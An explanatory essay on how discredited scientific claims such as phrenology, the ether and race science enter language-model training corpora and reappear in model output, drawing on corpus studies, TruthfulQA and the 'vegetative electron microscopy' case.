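# How language models inherit and revive discredited science

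## What discredited science is and why it stays in circulation

Discredited science consists of claims once presented as scientific that the relevant field has since rejected because of the evidence. Some were theories that good researchers held for good reasons, such as the ether that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Others are doctrines that people kept defending in print long after the evidence contradicted them, such as the ranking of human races by innate ability. Rejected claims stay in circulation because libraries keep the original books, encyclopedias describe the claims, and websites still promote them to people who never heard that they failed.

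Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train on this record. In it, one writer asserts that bumps on the skull reveal character, another mocks the idea and a third half-remembers it, usually with no label to show which is which. What a model learns from such text depends partly on how the claim fell out of favour.

### Four ways a claim loses standing

A scientific claim can be discredited when a better theory replaces it, tests refute it, a journal withdraws the paper that made it, or its field rejects it while a group of advocates continues to support it. These routes overlap, since the claim in a withdrawn paper has often also failed tests, but they leave different traces in print.

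The luminiferous ether is usually called a superseded theory, meaning one that working scientists held in good faith and later replaced with a better one. Physicists had good evidence that light was a wave, and assumed that it needed a medium, the ether, to travel through. If the Earth moves through this medium at its orbital speed *v*, about 30 kilometres per second, light should take slightly longer to make a round trip along the direction of motion than across it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths of length *L* (about 11 metres), recombined them and slowly turned the apparatus. The resulting pattern of light and dark fringes should have shifted by about 2*Lv*²/λ*c*², where λ is the wavelength of the light and *c* its speed. That comes to roughly 0.4 of a fringe, and they saw less than a twentieth of it. George FitzGerald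 and Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the effect. In 1905 Albert Einstein's special relativity gave the same predictions without an ether, and physicists gradually stopped using one.

Phrenology, the doctrine that the shape of the skull reveals a person's character, failed its tests. The physician Franz Joseph Gall began lecturing on it in Vienna in the 1790s. According to Bauerle (2026), in *The Pseudoscience of Phrenology*, Gall divided the mind into 27 faculties, gave each its own organ in the brain, and supposed that the organs pressed on the skull to make bumps and hollows that could be felt by hand. He put the organ for murder above the ears because he had noticed a bulge there on carnivorous animals, a student who liked torturing animals, an executioner and a butcher. His pupil Johann Spurzheim raised the number of organs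 to 35 and carried the doctrine to Britain and the United States. Reviewers at the time disagreed about it. Bauerle quotes one who in 1815 called phrenology "a piece of thorough quackery from beginning to end", while *Phrenology*, a medical review of 1823, treated it as a serious doctrine. *Phrenology Examined*, an 1846 review of a hostile book by the French physiologist Pierre Flourens, declared, "We are phrenologists; but we desire the truth."

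In the 1860s and 1870s, Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke studied patients with brain damage and traced language to patches of cortex near the ear. Their work supported Gall's general idea that different parts of the brain do different jobs, but it contradicted the phrenologists' map, which put language below the eye. In *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology*, Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi (2018) ran a test that the phrenologists never had. They used brain scans of 5,724 people, measured the curvature of each scalp at 40,962 points, and looked for correlations with lifestyle measures that stood in for Gall's faculties, such as number of sexual partners for "amativeness" and beef intake for murderousness. They found no significant correlations. The stand-ins are loose, and the researchers chose them partly in fun, so the null result on beef does not prove much. They also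 found that the folding of the brain explained very little of the variation in the shape of the scalp above it. This is more damaging to phrenology because it does not depend on the stand-ins, and it means that feeling someone's scalp reveals very little about the folding of the brain beneath.

Lamarckian inheritance also failed on evidence, though less cleanly. In 1809 Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed that animals pass on the bodily changes they acquire through use and disuse. August Weismann argued in the 1880s that egg and sperm cells are separate from the rest of the body, so a blacksmith cannot pass on the muscles he builds at work. He also cut the tails off five generations of mice and got 901 young, all with normal tails. Critics fairly replied that Lamarck did not have mutilation in mind. Genetics settled the matter after 1900 by showing what organisms do inherit. The theory was revived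 in the Soviet Union, where the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's backing, drove genetics out of teaching and research in 1948. Genetics did not recover there until the mid-1960s. Biologists have since found that some chemical marks on DNA do pass to offspring, mostly for a few generations. The theory that failed is therefore strong Lamarckism, the claim that acquired changes of this kind are a main cause of adaptation.

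Some popular psychology myths, such as the claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains, did not originate with scientists. William James wrote in 1907 that people use only a small part of their mental and physical resources. In 1936 the broadcaster Lowell Thomas, introducing Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, turned this into ten per cent and attributed the figure to James. Brain imaging shows activity throughout the brain, and damage to almost any region causes some loss of function. The theory of learning styles, which holds that pupils learn best when teaching matches their visual, auditory or other preference, had more academic backing. But when Harold Pashler and colleagues reviewed the research in 2008, they found almost no properly designed studies that supported it and several that contradicted it. Surveys still find that large shares of the public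 and of teachers believe both claims.

When a journal retracts a paper, it formally withdraws the document, which affects the claim only indirectly. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and twelve co-authors described twelve children in *The Lancet* and suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. In 2002 a Danish study of more than half a million children found no such link. *The Lancet* did not fully retract the paper until eight years later, after Britain's medical regulator had found that Wakefield acted dishonestly. A retracted paper can also return to print. In 2013 a journal retracted Gilles-Éric Séralini's 2012 study of tumours in rats that ate genetically modified maize because the editor judged the results inconclusive, and another journal republished it the next year.

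Race science is the clearest case of a doctrine that advocates have maintained against the evidence. In *Crania Americana* (1839), the American physician Samuel Morton used skulls to argue that Native Americans were "slow in acquiring knowledge", and the physician Charles Caldwell used them to argue that Africans were unfit for freedom. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) traces the doctrine from there through Harry Laughlin's model sterilisation law in the United States to the racial laws of Nazi Germany, which sterilised more than 400,000 people against their will. UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural body, published a statement against the doctrine in 1950. In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated that about 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within populations and only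 a small share between the traditional races. Geneticists can still infer a person's ancestry by combining many small differences, but they have found nothing like the discrete, ranked types that Morton described. The doctrine still had an outlet in *Mankind Quarterly*, which the former Nazi scientist Otmar von Verschuer and the British eugenicist Roger Pearson helped found in 1960 and which went on publishing eugenics research.

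### Why philosophers dispute any single test

Race science is commonly called pseudoscience, meaning a doctrine that lacks scientific support but that its supporters present as science and maintain despite the evidence against it. Philosophers have looked for a more precise test but have not agreed on one.

The best-known proposal, Karl Popper's, is that a theory is scientific if some conceivable observation would contradict it. Most philosophers who work on the question now think the proposal fails, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*. Laudan (1983) gave the most quoted reason in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, which is that the proposal counts flat-earthers, astrologers and Bigfoot hunters as scientific, provided they can name an observation that would change their minds. Phrenology also meets the criterion, since a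 brain scanner can contradict it. Whether a theory is testable depends on what it means, so a theory can be testable even if it fails every test.

Laudan argued more broadly that a useful test for science needs conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. A merely necessary condition could exclude astrology, but it couldn't establish that physics is a science. A merely sufficient condition could establish that, but astrology might fail it and still be a science. Laudan thought nobody would find conditions that are both, because the activities we call science have too little in common. Some sciences are well tested and others are speculative, and much of what carpenters know is better supported than much of cosmology. He advised dropping the word "pseudo-science" and asking whether the evidence supports each claim.

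Others think the distinction between science and pseudoscience is worth keeping, and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci wrote a reply defending it. Sven Ove Hansson's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares a palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's with a creationist who believes that people lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus*. Both are wrong, but the palaeontologist will listen to colleagues and probably give way, whereas the creationist has ready-made ways around the objection. Calling both beliefs "unsupported" hides this difference. Yet Hansson does not claim that anyone has found a working test. Scholars agree almost completely on which doctrines are pseudosciences but hardly at all on why, and one compilation he cites lists 70 separate criteria, which nobody could apply.

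Hansson also insists that the label "pseudoscience" depends on the date. Newton's theory of gravity was excellent science in the nineteenth century, but someone who claimed today that it holds exactly would be doing pseudoscience. The working definition of discredited science also depends on the date. A claim is discredited if the field that knows the subject has rejected it on evidence, a test that doesn't require settling what science is. Fields make mistakes, so the label is always provisional. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's continental drift for decades after 1912, then accepted in the 1960s that continents move. None of the six cases looks likely to be reversed in this way.

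### Why refuted claims persist

Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, examined whether scientists stop citing a finding once better evidence contradicts it. They began with two studies from 1993 that observed people who chose to take vitamin E and found they had roughly 40 per cent less heart disease. In January 2000 the HOPE trial, which assigned vitamin E or a dummy pill at random, found no benefit, with a relative risk of 1.05 (1 means no effect). A pooled analysis in 2004 suggested that high doses slightly raise the risk of death.

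The researchers then read samples of the articles that cited the 1993 studies and classed each by its stance on vitamin E.

| Year of citing article | Favourable | Equivocal | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 77.4% | 20.8% | 1.9% |
| 2001 | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| 2005 | 50.0% | 16.1% | 33.9% |

Five years after the trial, half the articles that cited the old studies still supported the claim. Tatsioni and colleagues acknowledge that this sample leans towards believers, because people who cite the old studies are more likely to agree with them. They therefore also sampled articles from 2005 that cited the HOPE trial itself, and only 41.4 per cent of those were unfavourable to vitamin E. Support for beta-carotene persisted too. An influential 1981 review had proposed it as protection against cancer, and trials contradicted the idea between 1994 and 1996, yet 62.5 per cent of the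 articles that cited the review in 2006 were favourable. All the citations came from specialty journals, and the favourable articles did not discuss the contrary trials.

By 2006, citations of the vitamin E studies had fallen to a fifth of their peak, while other articles of the same age from the same journal were still cited at more than half of theirs. Much of the field seems to have dropped the claim by no longer mentioning it. That is sensible for busy researchers, but it leaves the old assertions in print with few corrections beside them.

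Textbooks keep errors in circulation because their authors consult other textbooks. The map of the tongue, with sweetness at the tip and bitterness at the back, goes back to a 1901 German study that measured small differences in sensitivity. Edwin Boring redrew the data in a 1942 history of psychology in a way that made the differences look large, and schoolbooks turned his graph into separate zones. Virginia Collings repeated the measurements in 1974 and again found only small differences, but the map was still in schoolbooks decades later. Popular books are even harder to correct because no one recalls them. Carnegie's book is still on sale, and so is *Drawing on the Right Side of the Brain* (1979), which helped spread the idea that creativity lives in one hemisphere.

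People who trust science can be more likely to believe a false claim when it cites scientists. *Misplaced trust* (O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin, 2021) reports four experiments with a total of 1,991 American adults. In the first, participants read an article claiming that a government laboratory had created the "Valza Virus", which the researchers had made up. Half read a version that cited scientists at prominent universities, and half read one that cited activists. Participants then rated how much they believed the article on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people with high trust in science, average belief was 2.90 when the article cited activists and 3.77 when it cited scientists. Among people with low trust, the averages were 3.90 and 3.82, so citing scientists made little difference.

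Readers who trusted science believed the false claims less overall. Their scepticism disappeared when the article cited scientists, but they did not become more gullible than other readers. Two further experiments found a similar pattern for belief, one with a nationally representative sample and the other with articles about genetically modified food that drew on Séralini's withdrawn study. In the last experiment, O'Brien and colleagues first asked some participants for three examples of people needing to think for themselves. This lowered belief from 3.54 to 3.23, whether or not the article cited scientists. The effects are modest and come from reading a single article online, but they show that people use the look of science as a shortcut for judging its reliability.

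### Machine learning as a new source of respectability

Machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data, can supply that look. Andrews and colleagues argue that researchers have used it to revive physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from the face. Their examples are mostly image classifiers rather than language models. Wu and Zhang trained a program on identity photographs of Chinese citizens and reported that it identified criminals with 89.5 per cent accuracy and without the biases of human observers. Wang and Kosinski predicted sexual orientation from social-media photographs, with 81 per cent accuracy for men and 71 per cent for women, and took this as support for a theory about hormones in the womb.

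Andrews and colleagues accept that the programs found real patterns but object to inferring causes from them. Kabir and colleagues claimed to detect autism from faces using pictures "gathered from the web". Autism has no known facial signs, and the sample pictures appear to show people with chromosomal disorders such as Down syndrome, so the program presumably learned to recognise those. Pictures of convicted criminals are mostly mugshots, so a program may learn to recognise mugshot lighting and expressions. High accuracy doesn't show that a program has found the link between faces and inner traits that physiognomists claim, because a program that has learned the wrong thing scores just as well on more pictures of the same kind. People also supply the labels, so a program that reproduces them is still reproducing human judgement.

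The appeal to data without theory is old. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, wanted to collect facts free of any theory that might prejudice him, and Andrews and colleagues find the same hope in the modern papers. Their argument seems right for the studies they examine, none of which ruled out rival explanations. It does not show that every correlation between appearance and behaviour is an illusion, and they do not claim it does.

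### How a language model takes in text

A language model can revive an old theory through the text it handles, without any researcher setting out to test the theory. The model breaks text into tokens, which are short strings of characters, and calculates with the number assigned to each one. A common word is usually one token, but a rarer one such as "phrenology" may split into several.

The corpus is the text a model trains on. Developers assemble it from web pages, scientific papers, computer code, books, including old ones whose copyright has expired, and many other sources. A large model's corpus contains trillions of tokens, far more than any group of people could read and check.

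Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of its corpus. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did follow more probable, whether or not the text is true. It does this by minimising the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token.

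A model straight from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant with a particular manner and set of standards. Developers train it on examples of good answers, on ratings of its own answers by people or other models, and on tasks with checkable results. This training strongly affects whether the assistant endorses a claim, meaning it says in its own voice that the claim is true or well supported, or only describes the claim or attributes it to someone else.

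Retrieval means fetching documents while answering and adding them to the model's input, as when a chatbot searches the web. It can supply facts newer than the corpus without changing the model's parameters. It can also supply a paper that a journal has retracted, and if that copy carries no retraction notice, it looks just like a sound paper.

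## How refuted theories get into training text

Books, articles and papers usually enter a training corpus as plain text, without the book's publication date, the website around the article or any notice the journal later posted about the paper. These are often the only signs that a claim has been refuted.

### Old books and expired copyright

In the United States, copyright in an older book lasts at most 95 years from publication, so since January 2026 anyone has been free to copy books published in 1930 or earlier. This matters most to people who build open corpora, which others may inspect and reuse. They can't give away most recent books without permission, so they rely on old books from libraries.

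*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2025) describes 983,004 volumes from Harvard's libraries, totalling about 242 billion tokens. The catalogue dates about 60 per cent of the wider collection to 1820–1920, and more than a third to 1880–1910. A further 32 per cent has no usable date, so the true shares are probably higher.

Between 1880 and 1910, physicists routinely taught the ether, many biologists still thought that animals could pass on acquired characteristics, and eugenics was becoming respectable. Phrenology had lost most of its scientific supporters by then, but publishers still sold phrenology manuals. Books and journals of the time also contain some rebuttals, such as Flourens's attack on phrenology and Michelson and Morley's experiment. Most rebuttals of race science came too late to appear there. Lewontin's 1972 paper on human variation stays in copyright in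 the United States until the end of 2067, so an open corpus can freely include Morton's skull measurements but has to get the genetics from newer, openly licensed text.

The catalogue doesn't show how many of the Harvard volumes defend a refuted theory. Cargnelutti and colleagues trained a small model to sort the collection into 20 broad subjects, and it put 11.2 per cent under science and 3.2 per cent under medicine. But they used the Library of Congress scheme, which files phrenology with psychology, in the same broad class as philosophy and religion, and eugenics with the social sciences.

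Old text makes up a larger share of some other corpora. For *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) assembled about 2 trillion tokens, of which 886 billion (44 per cent) come from old books and newspapers. They corrected scanning errors, replaced personal details, removed duplicates and screened for harmful language, but they list no step that tests whether a statement is true. The screening may catch crude race science, but it would not catch a textbook account of the ether, which contains no harmful language.

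Developers can weaken the effect by choosing how much of each source to use. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered 8 terabytes of text that is openly licensed or out of copyright. It includes about 137,000 books from before 1929, 135,000 from the Library of Congress, 72,000 from the online library Project Gutenberg and a large archive on natural history. Before training their Comma models, they trained a small test model on each of the larger sources, tested it on standard questions and gave more weight to sources that scored well. They used the best sources six times but only a quarter of the Library of Congress books. The four collections of old books supplied 2.1 per cent of the main mixture, or 21 billion of its 999 billion tokens. The researchers left these collections out of the last stage of training, which used the text they rated highest.

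Wikipedia and its sister sites supplied four times as much, 86 billion tokens. Wikipedia's editors call phrenology a pseudoscience in the first sentence of their article on it. But some old science also comes in through a sister site, Wikisource, where volunteers transcribe old works such as the 1911 *Encyclopædia Britannica*.

Langlais and colleagues say recent large models are trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. All of Institutional Books would be less than 1 per cent of the upper figure. The public-domain effect is therefore strong in open corpora and probably weak in the biggest commercial models, although their developers rarely publish what they train on. Public-domain books that make up little of a corpus can still make up much of its text on one subject. Few people write at length about the organ of amativeness today, and a single phrenology manual may contain more on it than hundreds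 of modern web pages.

Old books easily lose their dates when they become training text. Cargnelutti and colleagues supply each volume's date and title in separate fields and warn users that some of the content is inaccurate, but a developer who trains on the text field alone drops the date, title and warning. The text itself usually includes the title page, but training procedures cut long documents into pieces. Kandpal and colleagues used pieces of 4,096 tokens. At that length, an average Harvard volume of about 231,000 tokens would make about 56 pieces, and only the first would include the title page. In the rest, only the old-fashioned prose would indicate that the book is old.

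### Different languages, different dates

Copyright also affects which refuted theories a corpus contains in each language. Most European countries protect a work for 70 years after its author's death, so anyone building a corpus has to find out when each author died. For many of the collections in Common Corpus, including the Spanish, Italian and Portuguese books, Langlais and colleagues used a simpler rule and kept only titles from before 1884. The Italian collection accounts for about 18 billion of the corpus's 25 billion Italian tokens, so nearly three quarters of the Italian text comes from before 1884.

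A library that stops in 1883 has its own mix of errors. It can include plenty of phrenology, which Mariano Cubí promoted around Spain in the 1840s, but very little eugenics, a word Galton coined in 1883. It also lacks Weismann's mice, the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and nearly all of genetics. The historical English text runs into the 1920s, so it contains both the critics of the ether and American eugenics at its height.

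The German newspapers in Common Corpus date from 1794 to 1957, which includes the Nazi years, but the range alone does not show how many issues come from those years. A collection of old Russian books would miss Lysenko's campaign, because it began in the 1930s and his writings are still in copyright. A model would have to learn about it from the web or from newer books.

All this is inference from dates. It suggests which theories could be present in each language, but measuring how the languages differ would mean counting particular claims in the training text, including web text, which makes up most of it in many languages.

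### Web pages

Much of the web text in training corpora comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has been copying billions of pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Its archive includes pages that repeat the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains, pages from companies that sell courses on learning styles, and pages from clinics that advertise treatments no trial supports. It also includes pages that debunk these claims.

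A web page's warnings are often outside its main text. Software that prepares pages for training keeps the article and removes menus, sidebars and footers, as Kandpal and colleagues did with their training pages. In the United States, sellers of dietary supplements who make certain health claims must state that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated those claims. Many sites put this statement in the footer, so the software is likely to remove it and keep the claim. Kandpal and colleagues also ran a program that scores text quality, but they set it to remove only the noisiest pages, so a well-written sales page would pass.

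Some training-text formats keep corrections with the errors they address. Kandpal and colleagues put each question from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, in one document with all its answers and comments, so a wrong answer stays with any objections users posted to it.

Readers also judge a page by where they found it, and a training corpus can lose that information too. In Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, Stefan Baack of the Mozilla Foundation explains that developers often add Reddit posts to try to make a model more conversational. Many of those posts are jokes. The same article recalls that Google's AI search answers once recommended putting glue on pizza, advice that the news site 404 Media traced to a Reddit post. That error probably came from retrieval rather than training, but it shows how a joke can look like serious advice outside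 the thread where readers recognized it as a joke.

### Papers that journals have withdrawn

When a journal retracts a paper, it normally publishes a separate notice and marks its own copy. It cannot mark the copies that people have already saved, posted or put into a dataset. Retraction Watch (2025), a site that reports on withdrawn papers, lists more than 60,000 retractions in its database.

Scientific papers make up a far larger share of some corpora than old books do. Kandpal and colleagues took 6.3 million openly licensed papers from the peS2o collection and 4.1 million from PubMed Central, the American government's archive of biomedical research. Together these supply 31 per cent of the main Comma mixture. None of the filters they describe checks for retraction; the filters deal with language, length, scanning errors, faulty metadata and personal details. PubMed Central puts a banner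 on the web page of a retracted article, but Kandpal and colleagues converted the underlying data files, which may not include the banner.

The main mixture also repeats each peS2o paper six times, including any that have been retracted. The number of retracted papers is uncertain, but if it were one in a thousand, there would be about 6,000. Selecting for open licences may raise the number. In 2023 the publisher Wiley retracted more than 8,000 articles from its Hindawi journals, which used the kind of licence that builders of open corpora look for.

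Timing makes this harder to fix. The papers in peS2o run to October 2024, so if a journal retracts one of them in 2026, the dataset still contains it without a retraction notice. For a paper as notorious as Wakefield's, training text also includes thousands of pages explaining what was wrong with it. An obscure retracted paper on, say, wastewater has no such commentary, so the missing notice may have been the only warning.

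### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

A corpus can also contain science that nobody proposed. The best-traced example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that sounds like a laboratory technique. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist who investigates dubious research under a pseudonym noticed it in a paper on breaking down ibuprofen in wastewater and pointed it out online in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan, searched for the phrase and found it in several more papers, most with authors from Iran.

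Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a scanned 1959 article printed in two columns. On one line, the word "vegetative", from a passage about cell walls, is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the next column, so a program that reads straight across the page joins them. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found the same kind of misreading in two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*.

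They found a second source in two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, that used "vegetative electron microscopy" in their English captions and abstracts, apparently because someone mistyped or mistranslated the Farsi. The Farsi words for "scanning" (*robeshi*) and "vegetative" (*ruyeshi*) differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had picked up the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by having them continue passages from the 1950s papers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the phrase, but two earlier models, GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. For one passage, the 17 continuations that GPT-3.5 rated most likely all used it. The phrase also turned up in the later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as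 the most likely source.

The tests show that GPT-3 and several later models had learned the phrase. The link to Common Crawl is a reasonable inference, because OpenAI had said that most of GPT-3's text came from there, while GPT-2 had trained on pages that Reddit users linked to. But GPT-3 also trained on two collections of books that OpenAI barely described. It also had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and larger models memorise more rare strings, so GPT-2's training text might have included the phrase without the model memorising it.

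It is less clear that models put the phrase into the papers. Freethink's report that the team had "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory is too strong. The 2017 and 2019 papers came out before GPT-3, and the Farsi slip explains them without a scan or a model. Magazinov's 1959 article also comes up in an ordinary search for the phrase. With so many two-column pages online, a chance match is not very surprising.

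The phrase became more common in the 2020s, when researchers began using language models to help them write. Copying could also explain the increase. The wastewater paper matched a Farsi advertisement on Telegram that offered authorship for sale, and businesses that produce papers to order often reuse their own text. None of the tests links a particular paper to a particular model.

By April 2025, Snoswell and colleagues had counted 22 papers on Google Scholar containing the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Publishers have dealt with them inconsistently. Springer Nature retracted a wastewater paper in 2024, citing concerns that included compromised peer review and nonstandard phrases. MDPI changed the wording in another paper to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended a 2024 paper, saying the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although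 the material was cellulose made by bacteria. It later issued a correction.

Researchers could trace this error because the phrase is so odd that anyone who finds it in a model's output knows roughly where to look for its source. But the claim that the Earth moves through the ether appears in thousands of books, so no one could say which of them a model learned it from.

### Model-written text

A false claim can also return to a corpus after a model has repeated it. Someone publishes a few paragraphs from a chatbot, Common Crawl copies the page, and a later model trains on the copy. Developers also deliberately train models on model-written text, called synthetic data. Either way, the claim loses its source and the signs of its age. A model's summary of a page of phrenology from 1840 may sound like a modern textbook.

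It is well established that machine-generated text gets into training data. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jesse Dodge and others that found such text, including patents translated by software, in a large web corpus before ChatGPT existed. Even careful collectors let some in. Kandpal and colleagues avoided text by language models, mainly because its copyright status is unsettled, but they used a speech-recognition model to transcribe 1.1 million YouTube videos. Langlais and colleagues repaired bad scans with a model built on Meta's Llama 3. They report that it is generally faithful but can rewrite badly damaged pages more than correct them, in which case it is guessing what a nineteenth-century author wrote.

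Evidence that a particular false claim has passed from a model into published text and then into a later model is much weaker. The closest case is "vegetative electron microscopy", which appears in papers, in models and in papers again. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could have learned it from the same old scans as GPT-3, or from papers that people wrote without a model. François Chollet, an AI researcher, told Freethink that the recycling of errors through model-written text is "definitely a real phenomenon" and predicted that it would cause more trouble as such text increased.

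Training models on text generated by earlier models may preserve some errors better than others. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on the output of the one before, with little or no fresh human text, and the rarer content tended to disappear first. If real corpora behave at all like this, a rare phrase created by a scanning error could fade over time, while a constantly repeated myth, such as the claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains, would survive.

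## How predicting text teaches a model false theories

A corpus with both phrenology manuals and articles mocking them gives a model two ways to continue a sentence about skulls. During pretraining, the model learns to give each continuation a probability that roughly matches how often it follows similar text in the corpus. That frequency depends on how many people wrote each thing and in what setting, whether or not they were right.

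### What the training loss rewards

The pretraining loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token, given all the tokens before it),

where *N* is the number of tokens in the corpus. Suppose the same unfinished sentence about skulls appears 100 times. Seventy writers finish it by saying that the skull reveals character, and 30 by saying that it doesn't. If the model gives the false ending a probability *p*, its average loss on the endings is −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*). This is lowest at *p* = 0.7, where it comes to 0.61 using natural logarithms. A model that gave the true ending 99 per cent would have a loss of 3.23, and training would push it back towards 70 per cent for the false one.

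The same holds for any set of continuations. If *q* is their distribution in the corpus after a given context and *p* is the model's distribution, the average loss equals H(*q*) + D(*q*‖*p*). The first term, the entropy, measures how varied the continuations are, and training can't change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *p* is from *q* and is zero only when they match. Neither term depends on whether a continuation is true.

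Real models only approximate this result. Most long prompts don't appear in any corpus, so a model has to generalise from similar text. Learning true statements about a subject can help, because they tend to fit together and knowing some makes others easier to predict. But a model also lowers its loss by learning what phrenologists wrote, since it has to predict the text of their books too.

### One model, two answers about phrenology

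A prompt changes the probabilities because it carries clues about what kind of text it comes from. If the kind of source settles what a text is likely to assert, then

P(assertion given prompt) = Σ P(source given prompt) × P(assertion given source),

where the sum runs over every kind of source in the corpus. By Bayes' rule, P(source given prompt) is proportional to how common the source is, multiplied by how likely such a source is to contain the prompt.

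This hypothetical example uses a corpus with three kinds of text about skulls and character, and two prompts. One prompt is a modern question, "Does the shape of the skull reveal a person's character?" The other is a Victorian opening, "The labours of Dr Gall having established the true organs of the mind, we may observe in the form of the cranium". All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of source | Chance that it affirms phrenology | Weight after modern question | Weight after Victorian opening |
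|---|---|---|---|
| Phrenology manual | 95% | 4% | 90% |
| Modern reference work | 2% | 80% | 4% |
| Casual web page | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| **Chance that the model affirms phrenology** | | **11.8%** | **88.0%** |

For the modern question, the sum is 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.16 × 0.40 = 0.118. A model that samples its answer from these probabilities would affirm phrenology about one time in eight, and one that always picks the most likely answer would deny it. More than half of the 11.8 per cent comes from careless web pages, and about a third from the manuals. After the Victorian opening, the model affirms phrenology almost nine times in ten with the same parameters.

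Doubling the number of manuals in this corpus would raise the first figure only from 11.8 to about 15 per cent. The prompt therefore matters much more here than the exact number of old books. This would not be true of a myth that most modern sources repeat, because the modern question would then also produce the false answer.

The formula describes the distribution that training pushes a model towards. The model does not literally keep a list of sources and look up their weights. Experiments are needed to show how closely real models match the distribution.

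### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The paper introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because such answers are likely given its training text. It contrasts this with GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123, which is wrong because the model had not learned multiplication well enough. A larger model should make fewer mistakes like the multiplication error but produce more imitative falsehoods, because it has learned its training text better.

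To build TruthfulQA, Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote questions and tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was truthful. Human judges separately marked whether each answer was informative.

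The largest GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. GPT-J, an open model with similar weaknesses, answered that people typically use about 20 per cent of their brains, which is double the figure in the popular myth but the same mistake. A person with internet access answered 94 per cent of a sample of the questions truthfully, and 87 per cent both truthfully and informatively.

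| GPT-3 version | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, prompt encouraging truth | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| 175 billion, prompt encouraging falsehood | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

With the standard prompt, larger versions of GPT-3 were less truthful, partly because the smaller ones gave less informative answers. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest gave a true but useless answer, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was slightly higher for the largest version than for the smallest. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where uninformative answers could not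 raise their scores. No model did significantly better than guessing on that version.

Lin and colleagues had dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 could answer, which also lowered its score. On the 380 unfiltered questions, it still had a lower average truth score than the smallest version, 0.284 against 0.378. In the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which they had not used for filtering, the share of truthful answers fell from 43.6 per cent at 125 million parameters to 26.8 per cent at 6 billion.

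Lin and colleagues tested whether odd wording caused the errors by changing one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense. Larger models did better on these controls. The researchers also paraphrased the original questions, and the scores barely changed. These results make it unlikely that phrasing caused most of the errors. The evidence for imitation is still indirect, because it is based on the pattern of answers rather than counts of false claims in the training text.

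The last two rows of the table fit the mixture account, since changing only the prompt raised the same model's share of truthful answers from 12.5 to 58.1 per cent. However, the prompt that encouraged truth worked largely by making the model's answers noncommittal. It raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by only about three percentage points over the standard prompt.

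### Why larger models did worse and then better

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, looked for other tasks on which models get worse as they get better at predicting text. They ran a public contest, received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. In one winning task, models had to conclude that P is false from "If P then Q" and the fact that Q is false, a step that people often get wrong. McKenzie and colleagues attributed the decline on this task to imitation of bad patterns in the training text.

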